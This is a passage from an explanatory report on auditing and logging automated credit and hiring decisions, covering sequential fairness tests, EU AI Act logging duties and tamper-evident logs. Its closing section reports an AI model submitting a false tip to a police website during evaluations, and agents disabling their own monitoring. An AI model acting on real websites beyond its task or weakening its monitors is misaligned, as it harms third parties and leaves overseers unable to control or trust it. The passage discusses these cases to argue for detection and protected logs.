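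Nightly tests on a growing set of applicants reuse the data from earlier nights, so false alarms still build up, but more slowly than they would with independent tests. An auditor who keeps checking an ordinary test after every observation is certain to get a false alarm eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which allows each monthly test a false-alarm rate of 0.42%. This keeps the yearly rate below 5%, but the auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance. To raise an alarm, the gap must also differ from its expected value by about 2.9 standard errors instead of 2.0, where a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

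### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that an auditor can check after every loan applicant and stop at any time. The test follows an imaginary gambler who suspects that the lender favours one group and bets on each decision before seeing it.

1. The auditor states a null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute. In the basic version, the claim is that both groups have the same approval rate.
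2. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each new pair of decisions, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ. A positive stake is a bet that the lender favours group A, and a negative stake is a bet that it favours group B.
3. The auditor looks at the pair and multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(a − b), where a is 1 if the lender approved the group A applicant and 0 if it refused, and b is the same for group B.
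4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. For α = 5%, the limit is 20.

With a stake of 0.4, the first six pairs might go as follows.

| Pair | Group A applicant | Group B applicant | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Refused | Refused | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.96 |
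| 4 | Refused | Approved | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 6 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.65 |

A wealth of 1.65 is weak evidence. Nine winning pairs in a row from the start would have raised the wealth to 20.7 and ended the test.

If the lender approves both groups at the same rate, gains and losses balance on average, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes she chooses. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. If she had a 6% chance of reaching 20, her expected wealth would be at least 1.2 (6% of 20), which is impossible in a fair game. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of bets, so the auditor can check the wealth as often as she likes.

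A badly chosen stake can delay the detection of a real gap, but it cannot raise the false-alarm rate. In April, a random pair has a 28% chance of an approval for group A and a refusal for group B, and a 19% chance of the reverse. But a stake of 0.4 is so large that the gambler would tend to lose money even on these odds, because a win followed by a loss leaves her with only 84% of what she had. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair based on the results so far.

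The basic version would be of little use to the lender's auditor because January's gap was already five points. With the best fixed stake, the test would typically reject equal approval rates after about 1,100 pairs of January's applicants. To detect a widening gap, the auditor can subtract a tolerance of 0.05 from each difference, so the gambler profits on average only if the gap exceeds five points. In April, the gambler's wealth would then typically reach 20 after about 1,750 pairs with the best fixed stake, within the first eleven days of the month. The real procedure would take longer because it has to estimate the best stake from the data.

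Retraining brings back the false-alarm problem. If the auditor starts a new test for each monthly version, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year can again approach 46%. She can keep that chance at 5% by raising the limit from 20 to 240. April's alarm would then take about 3,200 pairs, which is still within the month.

She could also run one test through every version. Chugg and colleagues prove that the false-alarm guarantee still holds when the system is retrained or the population changes, as long as the groups' rates stay equal. But the test is sure to detect a gap only if the gap lasts. If one bad version is in use for a month and the next corrects it, the wealth may never reach the limit. An alarm also wouldn't identify which version was responsible.

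### How the betting test performed

Chugg and colleagues compared their method with a conventional test on records of credit-card defaults, US census data and synthetic health-insurance data. Among people with the same outcome, their models' average predictions differed between groups by about 3, 9 and 6 percentage points respectively. The conventional test shuffles the group labels many times to measure how often chance alone produces such a large gap. They applied it to each new batch of data, once without a correction for repeated testing and once with the permitted false-alarm rate halved for every batch.

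Without the correction, the test raised false alarms far more often than intended. It occasionally detected unfairness sooner than betting did, but only when it also raised false alarms in more than half of the runs on a fair model. The corrected version was slower. Betting kept false alarms within the permitted rate and was almost always the fastest method at any given false alarm rate.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test's false-alarm rate stayed within its limit, but even the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded a 10% rate, because it shuffles the data, which is valid only if their order doesn't matter. The researchers had made the fair models by adding the whole gap between the groups to the lower-scoring group's predictions, and they knew everyone's outcome from the start, which a lender would not.

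If the auditor has to stop before the wealth reaches 20, the method has an optional step in which a single random draw decides the result. With a wealth of 10, the auditor would find the lender unfair with a probability of one half. The error rate stays within its limit, but the step seems unsuitable for holding anyone to account, because a regulator could hardly defend a finding that depended on a coin toss.

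Zhou and colleagues extend betting to audits in which the auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results, as people often do when looking for faults in a language model. The method sometimes reached a firm conclusion after only 20 observations. It tests two claims at the same time: that the model performs adequately for every sufficiently large group, and that this auditor's strategy will eventually find a group for which the model performs inadequately. Refuting the second claim shows that the model passed this audit. That result supports a general conclusion about the model only if the strategy would have found a failing group had there been one.

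### How many applicants a test needs

A test that seldom raises false alarms can still miss real changes. Between January and April, the lender's approval gap widened from five points to nine. With 5,000 applicants from each group in each month, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 points, so a four-point change is 2.9 standard errors. For a lender with the same approval rates but only 200 applicants a month across both groups, the standard error would be 9.7 points, and the test would almost certainly miss the same change.

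| | 10,000 applicants a month | 200 applicants a month |
|---|---|---|
| Change from January to April, in standard errors | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance of detecting it at the 5% level | 83% | 7% |
| Chance at the 0.42% level, corrected for twelve tests | 53% | Less than 1% |

An auditor using the correction that protects the large lender from false alarms would therefore miss almost half of such changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, an auditor needs about 4,600 applicants from each group before the change and another 4,600 from each group after it. The small lender would need nearly four years to collect the applicants for each of these two periods.

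For very small groups, even the worst possible treatment may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many refusals a group of a given size must have before an auditor can conclude anything from a test. If a lender refuses 65% of all applicants, six people from the same village have a 7.5% chance of all being refused by coincidence, so an auditor testing at the 5% level would need a seventh refusal.

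Comparisons of error rates have even fewer usable cases. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) explain in *KAISEN* that, for medical models, a comparison of missed cases depends on how many people in the smaller group had the disease, not on the size of the group. If 10% of April's 1,650 borrowers in group B default, an auditor has 165 people with whom to test how well the model recognises defaulters. Roy and colleagues also warn that a result showing no disparity looks the same whether none exists or the group was too small to reveal one. An audit report should therefore state the smallest change that the test could reliably have detected.

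An auditor can catch small but lasting changes by adding up evidence over several months. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) contrasts a commercial tool from Amazon, which evaluates each period separately, with a CUSUM monitor, which accumulates small excesses. Suppose a single month's gap must exceed 6.9 points to raise an alarm. Gaps of 6.5, 6.3 and 6.7 points in three successive months would not raise one. A CUSUM monitor that adds up the excess above 5.5 points would reach running totals of 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0, and would raise an alarm in the third month if its limit were 3.

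Unlike the betting test, an ordinary CUSUM monitor doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Its designers choose the alarm threshold according to how long the monitor should run, on average, before the first false alarm. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, a threshold tuned on one set of simulated patients did not carry over to another, because false alarms and missed changes depended far more on the set of patients than on the disease. They used only synthetic data, but their result is a reason to check a threshold against several past years before relying on it.

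### Comparing two versions on the same applicants

An auditor can measure the effect of retraining with less noise by running both versions on the same people. On April's applicants, January's version had an approval gap of seven points and April's version had a gap of nine. Suppose the two versions disagree about 6% of applicants in each group. With a separate sample of 5,000 people per group for each version, the two-point difference would be 1.5 standard errors. With the same 5,000 people per group for both versions, it would be 4.1 standard errors, because the decisions on which the versions agree cancel out.

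This comparison could also help the small lender. Approval decisions require no repayment data, so the lender can run both versions on old applications. Two years of applications would provide 2,400 people from each group, and a two-point difference would then equal 2.8 standard errors. The result would describe how the versions treat past applicants, who may differ from April's applicants.

Comparisons of error rates are harder to interpret. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* tests them on simulated models whose true disparities the researchers knew. In one experiment, the researchers audited each of 20 repeatedly updated models 100 times. Each audit compared the updated model with the original on the same people, with 1,250 people in each of ten periods. The aim was to determine whether updating had changed the gap in true-positive rates, which are the shares of people with the outcome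 whom the model correctly identified. The possible findings were that the gap had grown or shrunk by more than half a percentage point, that it had changed by no more than that, or that the evidence was inconclusive.

The researchers calculated the uncertainty in three ways. The percentile method draws 10,000 new samples from the audit data and takes the middle 95% of the resulting estimates as the interval. The basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate, which changes its position but not its width. A variant of the basic method draws smaller samples.

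| Method | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller samples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

The percentile method left 96% of the audits inconclusive. The basic method with smaller samples gave more than six times as many correct verdicts, but 11% of its firm verdicts were wrong, compared with about 4% for the percentile method. Twenty of the basic method's errors were false findings that updating had reduced the gap, and in eight of those cases the gap had grown by more than half a point. A company that could choose the method after seeing the results could often turn an inconclusive audit into a favourable one, so the auditor should set both the method and the margin beforehand.

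An overly cautious method can miss a real change. In another simulation, updating had widened the gap by five points, but the most conservative method gave inconclusive results in all 2,000 audits.

Pairing, or testing both models on the same sample, doesn't always reduce the noise. The correlation between the models' predictions cut the variance of the comparison by almost half when both favoured the same group, but raised it by about half when they favoured opposite groups. With opposite groups, a sample that happens to make one group's results look better makes one model's gap look larger and the other's smaller, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

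Small gaps also tend to look larger than they are, because the size of a gap can't be negative. If a model treats two groups identically, samples of 500 and 2,000 people will still show an average gap of two points. In the researchers' example, the gap grew from zero in the original model to five points in the updated one, but the audit would show an average increase of only about three points. Averaging over ten periods reduces the random variation in this estimate but doesn't correct the bias.

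The choice of population can reverse the result. In census data on employment, updating the model narrowed the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when the researchers weighted the records to represent the population. The rate for Black people got worse under both methods, which the narrower gap alone would not have shown.

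### Monitors that update after every decision

Computer scientists who study runtime verification (checking a program while it runs) have built monitors that report a range for the gap after each decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a bank's loan decisions as one example. Its monitor can be used without knowing the bank's model, and it updates the range in less than a millisecond.

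A monitor that reports a range for the quantity it tracks can offer a pointwise or a uniform guarantee. A 95% pointwise guarantee means that the range reported at any one moment chosen in advance has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. A 95% uniform guarantee means that there is at least a 95% chance that every range the monitor ever reports contains the true value. An auditor who watches continuously and acts on the first worrying figure needs a uniform guarantee, because each look is another chance of error, which is also why repeated tests need a correction.

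Henzinger and colleagues obtain a uniform guarantee by spreading the permitted 5% error over time. They allow about 3% for the first observation, 0.8% for the second, 0.3% for the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. This widens the range. In their most general monitor, the range after 10,000 observations is about 2.5 times as wide as the pointwise one.

These monitors assume that the process behind the decisions stays the same. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) describes an earlier version that works when the monitor sees only part of the system, but it needs a process that has settled into a stable pattern. A lender that retrains its model every month does not meet this assumption. It would have to restart the monitor with each version, and even then its applicants might change within the month.

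*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that allows for change if the size of the change is known. In the paper's example, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one. If 30 people in a group of 1,000 repay and 10 default, the group's average score rises by 0.02. The monitor records these shifts, subtracts them from the scores it observes to estimate the group's starting average, and adds them back to estimate the current average.

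In simulations, the monitor's ranges followed the true gap in credit scores. In the same simulations, a bank that simply maximised its returns produced a fairer distribution of scores in the long run than one that gave eligible people in both groups an equal chance of a loan. Equal chances can harm a disadvantaged group if they lead to more loans that its members cannot repay, because each default lowers the group's average score.

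The monitor requires an exact description of how each event changes the average, and it requires each loan's outcome to be visible immediately. Its guarantee is also only pointwise, meaning that it holds at any single time but not at all times together. The lender could use the monitor for something like a published scoring rule, but not for the effect of its next retraining, which nobody knows in advance.

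### Late and missing outcomes

Some data can arrive too late for monitoring, however many applicants the auditor examines. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives loan defaults as an example. If the lender counts a default only after twelve months, the auditor cannot calculate the error rates of April's version until the following April, when the lender will have retrained the model twelve times. The auditor can calculate approval rates without this wait. The auditor could use missed first payments as an early warning, but would have to check how well they predict defaults in each group.

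A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,500 of April's 1,650 borrowers in group B repay, and the auditor wants to know what share of the group's creditworthy applicants received a loan. The answer is 100% if none of the 3,350 refused applicants would have repaid, and 31% if all of them would have. A larger lender would have the same range, because every additional approval would come with about two more refusals.

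Lenders often fill the gap with reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing the missing outcomes, for instance by extrapolating from approved borrowers. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that refused applicants would have behaved like approved borrowers with similar characteristics. Real outcomes are much more informative. If the lender approved 100 of the refused applicants at random and 60 repaid, the auditor could narrow the range from 31–100% to about 39–47%.

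### Missing group labels

An auditor may also not know which group each person belongs to. American law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). Regulators have instead estimated race from surnames and addresses, including in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013. The usual method starts with how common a surname is in each racial group and adjusts the estimate for the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood.

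Errors in these labels mix the groups together. Suppose a fifth of the people labelled A belong to group B, a fifth of those labelled B belong to group A, and the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. April's true approval rates of 42% and 33% would appear as 40.2% and 34.8%. The gap would shrink from nine points to 5.4 and the impact ratio would rise from 0.79 to 0.87, so April would look almost like January. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in these figures without correcting them.

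The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because they are often related to where people live and how much they earn. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which disparities looked larger with estimated race than with self-reported race, and other studies that found the opposite. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that the result also depends on how sure the auditor must be before assigning a person to a group. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), an auditor who has only such estimates generally cannot determine the true disparity. The auditor can still report the range of disparities that fit the data. If that range includes both 0.79 and 0.87, the auditor cannot tell whether April's version passed.

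### Decisions that change later data

A model's decisions can alter the outcomes that an auditor later uses to judge it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Jean Feng and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. If staff give extra care to the patients it rates as high-risk and fewer of them are readmitted, the predictions look wrong even though they were useful. The paper uses simulations to compare six ways of monitoring such a model, and notes that researchers have reached little agreement on what a monitor should measure in this situation.

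In lending, the same effect can make a bad prediction look good. Suppose a lender charges people it considers risky a higher interest rate, and some of them default because they can't afford the higher payments. Their defaults seem to confirm the model's predictions, and the model is then retrained on them. More records of the same kind would strengthen this false confirmation. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting such effects by intervening, and sketches how to repeat the test as part of monitoring. The lender could offer the ordinary interest rate to a random selection of the people it rates as risky, then compare their default rate with that of the risky borrowers who were charged more.

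## Logs that let a past decision be reconstructed

The applicant whom the lender refused in April wants to know about that decision, but statistical tests need hundreds or thousands of decisions. An audit of April's version would show a regulator how it treated group B as a whole. To judge this applicant's case, the regulator also needs to know what information the lender had, which version scored the application and what the loan officer did with the score.

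A log can supply these facts. It is a time-stamped record that a system writes as it works, so each entry describes the version in use at that moment. An entry about a refusal on 14 April can't go out of date the way an audit result can, because it describes only that refusal. For the same reason, an auditor would have to analyse many entries together to determine whether the lender treated group B fairly in April.

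### What the lender needs to keep

Suppose April's version gave the applicant a score of 592, below the threshold of 600. A loan officer opened the file and confirmed the refusal 25 seconds later. The lender needs six items to reconstruct the decision.

| Item | Entry for this refusal | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | Income of 2,400 a month, 14 months of credit history, and so on | Whether the lender relied on wrong information |
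| Version of the model, threshold and surrounding code | April version, threshold 600 | Which audit results apply, and whether another version would have decided differently |
| Reference to the training data | Repayment records for the 36 months to March | Whether faulty records taught the model to score such applicants too low |
| Output | Score of 592, refusal recommended | How close the applicant came, and whether a rerun gives the same result |
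| Reviewer's action | Officer 17 confirmed after 25 seconds | Whether a person considered the case |
| Time | 14 April, 10:32 | Which staff instructions applied, and whether a late document arrived before or after the decision |

The log has to store a copy of the inputs made at the time of the decision, because the lender's customer database keeps changing. If the applicant gets a better job after the decision and the lender updates their income, a rerun from the database would use the wrong figure. The surrounding code includes the steps that prepare an application for the model, such as a rule that treats a blank field as zero. The threshold needs its own entry because staff can change it without retraining the model.

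Successive versions of the model share most of their training data, so the lender can store each month's records once and note which months each version used, instead of copying the full dataset every month. If staff later correct or delete old records, those months will no longer contain the same data the model was trained on. A hash of the dataset, calculated on the day of training, would reveal such a change, but the lender couldn't recover the original records from it.

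With all six items, the lender's staff can run April's version on the recorded inputs while the regulator watches. Suppose they get 592 again, but the applicant's papers show 41 months of credit history instead of 14, because the lender overlooked an account at another bank. With the correct figure, April's version gives 618. A wrong input caused the refusal, and the lender can correct the error without anyone deciding whether the model is fair.

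If the inputs were correct, the regulator could ask the lender to run an earlier version. Suppose January's version gives the applicant 604. The refusal then depended on three rounds of retraining, and an auditor who compared only approval rates would miss this case. The lender would have to explain why April's score deserves more trust than January's.

Gaps in a log are hard to fill later, as Facchini found when trying to confirm which model had answered in the first round of the experiment on start-up founders. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The lender could therefore review its log after the first few complaints and start logging whatever information its staff had lacked.

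### Replaying a decision and explaining it

Running the old version of the model on the recorded inputs replays the decision. A replay can confirm that this version produces a refusal from those inputs, but it doesn't show why. Explaining the refusal requires identifying which characteristics lowered the score. A replay also can't show whether the lender should count those characteristics against applicants, because a model that unfairly marks down people with short credit histories will do so again in every replay.

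Staff can still use a replay to test an explanation. Suppose the lender's letter gave low income as the reason for refusing the applicant. Staff rerun the old version with the monthly income raised from 2,400 to 4,000 and everything else unchanged, and the score is 595, still below the cutoff of 600. The letter was misleading, because a much higher income would not have changed the result. Without the old version, the lender could offer any plausible reason and the regulator could not check it. The test is limited because income might matter only in combination with something else, such as existing debts.

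Some systems don't allow an exact replay. A language model may accept a CV on one run and reject it on the next. If an employer resubmits the same CV 100 times and the model rejects it 70 times, the employer learns that chance probably played a part in the original rejection. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the employer can't rerun it, and the recorded output is the only direct evidence left. An employer that rents a model therefore has even more reason than the lender to keep the complete request and reply.

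### Logging, traceability and reviewability

In *Outlining Traceability*, Joshua Kroll (2021) argues that traceability requires more than a record of events. People must be able to establish how a system worked, how its developers created it and for what purpose, so they can understand why it behaves as it does. The log of the April refusal contains a score of 592 and a threshold of 600. To trace the refusal, the regulator must also be able to find out who chose 600, what evidence they had, and which test results led someone to release April's version.

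Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh (2021) start from administrative law, under which courts review how officials reached a decision. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, they treat an automated decision as a process that involves people as well as software, starting before the model runs and continuing afterwards. They divide it into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask which records a reviewer would need from each stage. A regulator following this approach would also ask why the lender chose to score these loans automatically, and what its staff did when the applicant complained.

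The log records that the officer spent 25 seconds on the file, but not whether the officer was careless or whether managers had set a quota of 140 files an hour. To find out, the regulator would need the officers' instructions and staffing plans, which logging software doesn't produce.

A lender might object that reviewability has no natural limit, since almost any email could help a reviewer. Cobbe, Lee and Singh ask only for records that suit the context, but somebody has to decide which records those are, and the lender has an interest in choosing few. A regulator could limit that discretion by requiring the six items for every decision and a signed release note for every version, and leaving the rest to the lender.

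### What the AI Act requires

The EU's central rule on logging, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. It will apply to credit and hiring systems from December 2027. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, takes "lifetime" to mean the period until the organisation stops using the system, even if the organisation changes suppliers or moves its database.

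Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not include letting a refused applicant challenge a decision among these purposes.

The Act is far more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must at least record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit. The lender could record software errors, new releases and monthly approval rates, keep no record of individual decisions, and argue that it had complied. A regulator could reply that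 nobody can identify a risk to people's rights from aggregate figures alone. The regulator's reading fits the Act's stated aim of traceability better, but the wording allows either.

Article 19, as excerpted by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, also for at least six months according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The lender is both provider and deployer, so both duties apply to it.

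When two companies share a system, each can hold only part of the evidence. The vendor of a hiring tool may keep the model's inputs and outputs, while the employer keeps the recruiters' actions. The Act requires each company to keep logs only if they are under its control. If their logs don't share a reference number for each application, nobody can reliably match a recommendation to the recruiter's response. Their contract could require a shared number and give the employer a right to obtain the vendor's logs.

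Article 26(6), as reproduced in Cyberday's *Minimum log retention periods in deployed high-risk AI systems*, requires financial institutions subject to EU internal governance requirements to keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. They may therefore have to keep the logs for longer than six months. A lender not subject to those governance requirements would have to follow only the general rule.

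An organisation can have a written retention policy and still be unable to find its records. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that mid-sized companies usually have such policies but often lack proof that they cover the companies' AI systems. It also argues that an organisation chart is not evidence of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, their authority to decide and the circumstances in which they must intervene. A regulator could test all this by picking ten refusals and asking the lender to produce the complete records for each within a week.

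### A complaint after nine months

Suppose the applicant complains on 14 January, nine months after the refusal. If the six-month minimum applies and the lender keeps logs no longer than that, it will have deleted the entry in October. The technical documentation will still exist, because Article 18 requires providers to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use.

That documentation describes the system's design, data and testing, so it might show that April's version relied heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history. It would not contain this applicant's credit history, their score or the officer's action, so the regulator could learn how the lender generally scored applications in April but not whether it had made a mistake with this one. Even the general description of April's version might be missing if the lender had updated one document every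 month instead of keeping a dated copy for each version.

One reason to treat logs and technical documents differently is that logs grow with every decision and contain personal data, while one set of technical documents covers everybody and need not name anyone. But people often discover a problem late. An applicant may suspect discrimination only after hearing that a neighbour with similar finances got a loan.

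Keeping logs for only the minimum period also weakens an annual audit. An auditor who arrives on 14 January to examine every version from the previous year would find decisions going back only to mid-July. April's refusals would be gone, as would all other decisions from the first half of the year. A lender that relies on yearly audits should keep its logs for at least a year, plus the time the auditor needs to finish.

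Since the Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", a regulator could argue that six months is too short for lending. The most defensible period would last until the deadline for complaints and lawsuits has passed, or longer for any case still open. A lender could then delete most entries on a fixed date instead of keeping all of them indefinitely.

### Two unfinished standards

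Two technical standards in preparation could settle some of what the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to log events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that connects logging to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this division of labour as deliberate, under a 1991 cooperation agreement between the international and European standards bodies.

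Neither the international nor the European logging standard is final. The international standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to a European catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The German standards body lists its version as a project in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The European standard went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and its planned publication date is 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months before the Act's logging rules start to apply to credit and hiring. Companies that follow the standard will not be legally presumed to comply until the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

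The 2025 draft of the international standard describes a log entry as typically containing a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and perhaps an indication of severity. The model version is not listed separately, although a developer could include it in the source or the data. A lender's log entries could therefore contain every listed item without showing whether the March or April version of its model made a decision. The draft also lists events to log, including a user's request and its outcome, signs of unwanted bias or drift, and human intervention.

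Much of what that draft requires in a log seems better suited to technical faults than to disputed decisions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, mentions error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. April's version was working normally when it refused the applicant, so it produced no error code.

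Which events a company has to log depends on the risk, which the company assesses itself. Its technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria it used, so a regulator could read why the lender had decided not to record its officers' actions and challenge the reason. The documentation must also cover what happens when the log runs out of memory, which matters because a system that silently overwrites old entries could destroy evidence long before the retention period ends.

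The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability in general as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, which is close to Kroll's meaning. For Article 12, it uses a narrower definition, under which the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose.

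That test is hard to apply to a model that changes every month, because the result depends on which version counts as "the version placed on the market". April's version fails if it is compared with January's, even if the lender planned the retraining, but passes if it is compared with the lender's previous release, even though its impact ratio has dropped below the benchmark. Under the draft, providers are to log events that indicate a possible substantial modification and to keep reassessing which events they log. If they logged every retraining along with the results of its release tests, a regulator could compare those results with the original assessment.

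The European draft requires logs to be kept longer than the Act's minimum in some cases. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the logs must last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, which can be economic. A lender and an applicant could disagree about whether a loan refusal is reversible, because the lender can approve the loan later, but the house the applicant wanted may already have been sold to someone else.

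### Making later changes to a log visible

A log is weak evidence if the lender can rewrite it after a complaint. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) includes tamper-evident logs among the ways to check that humans can oversee a system. An outsider can detect a change to a tamper-evident log, but the lender may still be able to make one, and the original entry may not be recoverable.

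The simplest design is a hash chain, in which the lender's software includes in each entry a hash of the previous one. If somebody later changes the applicant's score from 592 to 542, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next. The lender could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, which would take seconds, so it also has to send the newest hash to the regulator every evening. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one the regulator holds.

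Checking one entry in a long chain takes a lot of work, because the regulator has to compute every hash from that entry to one it already holds. If it holds only the final hash of a million-entry log, checking an early entry means computing nearly a million hashes. The lender would also have to hand over every later entry, or at least its hash.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised, reduces this work. The software calculates a hash of every entry and combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. This final hash, the root, depends on every entry. In a log of eight entries, the lender can prove that entry 3 belongs to it as follows:

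1. The regulator calculates the hash of entry 3 and combines it with the hash of entry 4, which the lender supplies.
2. The regulator combines the result with the lender's hash for entries 1 and 2.
3. The regulator combines that result with the lender's hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the outcome with the root it received earlier.

For a log of eight entries, the lender must supply three hashes for the proof, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million entries, which would hold more than eight years of the lender's applications, therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The regulator does not see any other applicant's data, provided each entry contains a secret random number, as a cryptographic commitment does.

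If the lender sends the root at midnight, its staff can alter that day's entries until then without leaving a trace. The lender could also send one root to the regulator and show applicants another. Publishing every root would prevent this.

### Missing and false entries

Neither structure reveals an event that never entered the log. If a branch employee tells somebody not to bother applying, the system has nothing to record, and the root is still valid. If a manager told officers by telephone to be strict with applicants from a particular district, the log would contain the refusals but not the instruction that led to them.

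Receipts can expose some omissions. Suppose the lender gives every applicant a signed copy of their entry's hash when it announces the decision. If the lender later can't prove that the entry belongs to its log, the applicant can show that something is missing. A receipt helps only people who received a decision, so it wouldn't help someone the branch employee turned away.

A hash can show that a log entry has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the entry was true. The software might record 14 months of credit history for an applicant who had 41, and the wrong entry would still match its hash. An officer who knows that the lender measures review times could leave each file open for five minutes while doing something else. The decision software could also log April's model version while running March's, which is why some researchers want cryptographic proof of which model ran.

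Independent records can reveal some of these errors. The applicant's papers showed the missing account, and a building's door records might show that officer 17 was not at work on 14 April. A log is therefore more credible if it contains details that someone outside the lender can check.

### Who held the data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

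The plaintiffs wanted the electronic record of the moments before the crash, but Tesla said it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported that month that the plaintiffs had hired a self-described hacker, who recovered the data from a chip taken from the car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its own servers, but denied deliberately hiding it.

The car had recorded the event and sent the record to Tesla within minutes, but the plaintiffs depended on Tesla to find and produce it. Testing a current car would have been a poor substitute, because Tesla updates its software and the 2019 version was long out of date.

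The plaintiffs could bypass Tesla because they had access to the wrecked car. The lender's applicants have no such access, since every copy of the record is on the lender's computers. A receipt would at least prove that the entry existed on 14 April, making it hard for the lender to deny recording the decision. The lender could also deposit an encrypted copy of its log with an outside custodian, who would release a single entry at the request of a regulator or court. The custodian would have to hold working keys to the archive or ensure that someone else independent of the lender did.

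### A false tip that went unnoticed for two months

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026).

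Anthropic eventually identified the model and what it had done, so some record evidently survived. But a record alone does not alert anyone. The police could not easily have noticed, because a tip sent through a web form may not show that an AI model wrote it. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents such actions during tests instead of only recording them.

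At the lender, a two-month delay would cover 20,000 decisions and at least two versions of the model. An auditor who regularly reviewed the log would shorten the delay. The software could also send an immediate alert for certain events, such as when a version that nobody had approved for release makes a decision, or when an AI agent submits a form to a public authority. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that some agents have weakened the systems that monitor them, so a company should store an agent's log where the agent cannot change it or switch it off.

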